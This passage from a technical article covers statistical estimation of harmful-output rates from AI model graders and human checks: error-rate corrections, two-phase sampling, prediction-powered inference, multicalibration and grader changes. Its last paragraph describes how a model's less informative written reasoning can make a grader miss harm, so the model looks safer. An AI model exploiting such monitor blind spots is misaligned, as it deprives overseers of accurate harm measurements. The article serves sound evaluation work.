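The correction works reasonably well for common outcomes. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, describes a case in which a language model classified about 4,000 records and people checked about 100. The model's sensitivity was 73.5% and its specificity was 77.8%. The correction raised the model's estimate of the share of positive records from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%, which was precise enough for a business decision. A grader with the same error rates would be useless for a harm that affects 0.1% of replies, because it would flag about 22% of all replies.

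For a rare harm, the difficulty is estimating f. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless replies with the grader from the third row, and the company already knows m and r exactly:

| False positives among the 1,000 | Chance | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 211 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 2 | 18% | −11 |
| 3 or more | 8% | below −100 |

The corrected rate has a one in four chance of being negative, which is impossible for a true rate. This also happens in real evaluations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether AI recommendations exist in a store's catalogue. One of the two error rates for a film dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

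The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(m) + θ²Var(r) + (1 − θ)²Var(f)] / (r − f)².

When θ is 0.001, the formula multiplies the variance of r by one millionth and the variance of f by almost 1. It would take about 124,000 checked harmless replies to keep the standard error from f down to 10 per 100,000, but only 100 checked harmful replies to keep the standard error from r to about 3 per 100,000.

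*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) suggests checking a small pilot set and using it to divide the remaining checks between harmful and harmless replies. By the variance formula, the best division here is about 105 harmless replies for each harmful one. The paper's shortcut would give about 53, because it replaces the true rate of harmful replies with the measured rate, which false positives have nearly doubled.

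### Why the checks need the same sampling design

A grader's error rates vary across replies. The grader will probably make more mistakes on a conversation about medication doses than on a request for a recipe, and a risk-based sample contains far more of the difficult conversations.

In the million-reply example, the company grades 5,000 of the 10,000 replies that a classifier flagged and 5,000 of the 990,000 it did not flag. Suppose the grader wrongly marks as harmful 2% of the harmless replies in the flagged group and 0.02% of those in the other group. If people check all 10,000 graded replies, they find about 95 false positives among 9,698 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 1% in the graded sample. The rate across all traffic is 0.039%. Putting 1% into the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a negative harmful-output rate.

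Giving each checked reply its original weight, 2 or 198, solves the problem. The estimated false positive rate becomes (94 × 2 + 1 × 198)/(4,700 × 2 + 4,998 × 198), or 0.039%. Dobi and colleagues do the equivalent at Pinterest, where selection depends on views and risk scores. They draw the items for human checking with the same probability design as the main sample and reweight them to estimate the error rates that viewers experience. Examples that experts collected because they are instructive cannot be used to estimate these rates.

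Pinterest doesn't routinely correct its published figures. It monitors r and f, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human grades approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. In the example with a measured rate of 190, f is more than half of that.

### Language models and people as graders

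Pinterest replaced most human grading with language models, which cut the cost per label by about 95%. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single review by a trained person who was not a policy expert, using labels settled by experts as the truth. The figures are differences from that single reviewer in percentage points:

| Grader | Sensitivity, area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
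| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the size of the differences between them matters more than their ranking. In area A, Gemini caught 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude did, so switching from one to the other would have changed the measured rate substantially even if users saw the same outputs. Three model calls combined performed nearly as well as one human reviewer, and three human reviewers performed better than one.

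As that last result shows, human grades contain errors too. A correction based on them removes the difference between the model's grades and the human ones but leaves the human mistakes in place. The checking process can also hide the model's errors. In the catalogue study, the human labellers' form displayed the model's verdict, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. A company should hide the model's grade from the people who check it.

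### Letting people check part of what a model has graded

*Two-phase sampling* corrects the total directly, without estimating r or f. The company draws a large sample and a model grades all of it. People then grade a random part of that sample. Let hᵢ be the chance that a person checks reply i once it is in the large sample. The estimated number of harmful replies is

Σ gᵢ/πᵢ over the large sample + Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)/(πᵢhᵢ) over the checked replies,

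where yᵢ is now the person's grade. As in active inference, the model's grades cancel on average. This leaves Σ yᵢ/πᵢ over the large sample, so the estimate is design-unbiased for the human-graded total however bad the model is.

Suppose the service sent 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 were harmful. A model with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% grades a random sample of 100,000 replies, and people check every reply it flags and a tenth of the rest.

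| | Model says harmful | Model says harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies in the large sample | 190 | 99,810 |
| Actually harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Checked by people | 190 | 9,981 |
| Weight of a checked reply | 10 | 100 |
| Model errors that people find, on average | 100 | 1 |
| Correction to the total | −1,000 | +100 |

The model's total is 190 × 10 = 1,900, and the corrected total is 1,900 − 1,000 + 100 = 1,000. The standard error is about 13 per 100,000 replies. If people had graded a simple random sample of 10,171 replies without the model, the standard error would be about 31, and reducing it to 13 would take roughly 52,600 human grades.

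The large gain comes from having people check every reply the model flags. This removes all the false positives in the sample and takes 190 human grades, whereas the Rogan-Gladen approach needed 124,000 checks to estimate f precisely. The remaining uncertainty is due to harmful replies that the model missed. There is a 37% chance that people find none of them, in which case the estimate averages 900 and its margin of error is too narrow.

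*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same form. In its basic version the model grades a large set, people check a simple random part, and

estimated rate = model's rate in the large set + average of (y − g) among the checked replies.

Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 replies, or 5%. People check 100 of the 1,000, including 6 that the model flagged. They find that 3 of the 6 are harmless and that the model missed 1 harmful reply. The average of y − g, the human label minus the model's, is (1 − 3)/100, or −2%. Adding this to 5% gives an estimate of 3%. People found 4 harmful replies in their 100, but the estimate is below 4% because it adjusts for the sample having 6 flagged replies instead of the expected 5.

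Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) identifies it as the *difference estimator* that Cassel and co-authors described in 1976, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) also identifies it as the difference estimator. For samples with unequal weights, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a survey-weighted version. If the company tunes an AI grader's prompt on the same replies that people checked, the grader will look better on those replies than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

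A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ:

human rate among checked replies + λ × (model's rate in the large set − model's rate among checked replies).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. In the small example, a λ of 0.5 gives 4% + 0.5 × (5% − 6%) = 3.5%.

### Does the model save any human work?

Lee and colleagues ask when it is better for people to grade a random sample and leave the model out. For a harm that affects 100 in 100,000 replies and a model with r at 0.9 and f at 0.1%, the variance formulas give the following, assuming that the model grades so many replies that its own sampling error is negligible:

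| Method | Human grades needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- |
| People only | 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 135% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 110% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 57% |
| Two-phase sampling with the best split of checks | 12% |

The first four rows assume that people check a simple random sample. A model that grades 99.9% of harmless replies correctly can still make the estimate worse if the company combines its grades with human grades in a simple way. With f at 0.01%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would need less than a quarter of the number needed with human grading alone. The best λ is about 0.47, roughly the share of the model's flags that are correct.

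Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the middle three rows holds generally in large samples for yes-or-no grades by any imperfect model that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's choices between replies from Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to the right coverage. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrows down a win rate that can only be between 0 and 100%. In several cases, the intervals from the uncorrected grades never contained the true win rate. The widths don't carry over to harmful replies, which are rare, unlike the wins measured here.

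Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on similar data, and the Rogan-Gladen correction did not beat human grading alone for any of them. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

### Reusing old checks on a new population

Human checks are expensive, so a company will want to reuse last month's. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen estimator for this because it stays valid when the true rate changes, as long as r and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference with old checks also requires the grader's average error to stay the same, and that error depends on the true rate.

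For rare harms, Rogan-Gladen has only a small advantage over subtracting the average error. If the true rate doubles from 100 to 200 per 100,000 and the grader is unchanged, the measured rate is 280. Rogan-Gladen gives 200, and subtracting last month's average error of 90 gives 190. A change in the false positive rate, f, causes much larger errors. If the true rate stays at 100 but a new AI model's writing style raises f from 0.1% to 0.15%, the measured rate becomes 240. Correcting this with the old checks gives 156 with Rogan-Gladen or 150 with the average error, so both methods show a large increase when the true rate has not changed.

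Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no correction fully fixed the resulting error. The raw grades made Gemma look 12.7 points worse than Qwen, and a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models made it look 33.0 points worse. PPI++ with separate checks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

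A grader's errors don't necessarily cancel when it judges both models. On mathematics questions, where the grader was more accurate and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, the raw grades still showed a significant difference of 4.6 points. The same risk applies to replay comparisons that use a single model grader, such as OpenAI's. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates on each model separately before sharing checks between the models.

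*Multicalibration* offers some protection when the mix of traffic changes. Calibrated scores are right on average, but they can be wrong for particular groups. Suppose two thirds of the replies with a score of 0.2 are in English. If 10% of the English replies and 40% of the others are harmful, the score matches the overall rate of 20%. If the mix then shifts to half English, 25% of the replies are harmful, but their average score is still 0.2. A multicalibrated grader has to be right on average within each group, so it would score the English replies 0.1 and the others 0.4, and the average score would rise to 0.25 when the mix changed.

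Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates under *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the chance of a positive for a given kind of case doesn't. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in estimates based on a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. They stress that the human-labelled data should cover the main features that may differ between the populations.

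Calibrating for a group requires being able to identify it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which applies multicalibration to model graders, proves that giving the correction a direct indicator of a suspected bias removes two terms from the bound on the remaining error. But replacing the AI model can break the assumption of covariate shift. If the new model handles the same medical questions less safely, the old scores will understate the harm in every group, however well the company calibrated them. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that the scope of the guarantees under covariate shift needs more general study.

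Rare harms leave little data for calibration. At Facebook, people labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy, but some violations were as rare as 1 in 100,000, so on many days the labels included none (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*). The team pooled up to 30 days of labels, grouped items into a few bands by classifier score, and added a small allowance to each band for unseen violations. For the rarest violations, Facebook reported an upper limit instead of a central estimate. Dividing such data further by language and topic would leave most groups with no labelled violations.

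### When the grader changes, the trend changes

With constant error rates, the false positives largely cancel from a difference. If the true rate goes from θ₁ to θ₂, the measured change is (r − f)(θ₂ − θ₁), so a grader with r at 0.9 shows about 90% of the true change in absolute terms. A new grader breaks this. Suppose the true rate rises from 100 to 120, and between the two periods the company switches to a better grader with the same sensitivity and half the false positives:

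| Measured rate per 100,000 | Old period | New period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old grader, f = 0.1% | 190 | 208 |
| New grader, f = 0.05% | 140 | 158 |

The company publishes 190 and then 158, a fall of 17%, although harm rose by 20%. A grader can also change without anyone deciding to replace it, for example when its provider updates the underlying model. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can and re-test the grader on expert-labelled items.

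A revised policy can also change the measured rate, because it changes what counts as harmful. If the company starts to count unsafe dieting advice as harmful, the true rate can rise even if the system's outputs stay the same. The figures from before and after the revision may both be right, but the difference between them doesn't show a trend in the outputs.

Either break can be remedied by keeping the old period's probability sample, with its text and inclusion probabilities, and grading it again with both graders. Rerunning the old grader shows whether its verdicts have changed. Running the new one gives the missing figure of 140, so the comparison becomes 140 to 158, a rise of 13%. This understates the true rise, because false positives inflate both figures, but it has the right sign.

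The company then needs to link the rest of the old series to the new one. It could subtract 50 from each old figure or multiply each by 140/190. For an earlier week when the old grader measured 300, subtracting gives 250 and multiplying gives 221. The new grader would have given 250, because the two graders differ only in false positives, which add a nearly constant number. If they differed only in sensitivity and had no false positives, multiplying would be right. Regrading samples from two or more old periods with different measured rates would help the company tell which rule fits.

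Regrading the same replies is also fairly precise because, as in a paired replay, only disagreements add noise. If the two graders disagree on 50 of 100,000 replies, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 7 per 100,000. It would be about 18 per 100,000 if each grader had a separate sample of 100,000 replies.

Regrading the same replies holds the text fixed, so any difference comes from the grader. An account panel can't isolate the grader's effect this way, because it follows the same accounts but grades new replies. A change in the grader therefore affects a panel as much as it affects a fresh sample. Regrading requires the company to keep the text, which privacy rules or users' deletions may prevent. Where that is likely, the company can run both graders on current traffic for a few weeks before it retires the old one.

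At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues also regrade the same sampled items when a figure jumps unexpectedly, and they send the positives with the most influence on the estimate to experts. If grader errors caused the jump, they re-estimate r and f and correct the figures for the affected days.

Regrading old replies cannot detect a loss of sensitivity caused by a change in the model's written reasoning. Some graders read this reasoning along with the reply, for instance to check whether the model knowingly made up a source. If a later model writes shorter or less informative reasoning, such a grader will miss more of the harm. With the true rate at 100 and f at 0.1%, a drop in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the measured rate from 190 to 160, which makes the model appear safer. The old sample still contains the old model's fuller reasoning, so the grader would perform as well on it as before.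 To detect the loss, people have to check a random sample of the new model's replies, including those the grader passed, against evidence other than the reasoning, such as the sources themselves or the record of the model's actions.
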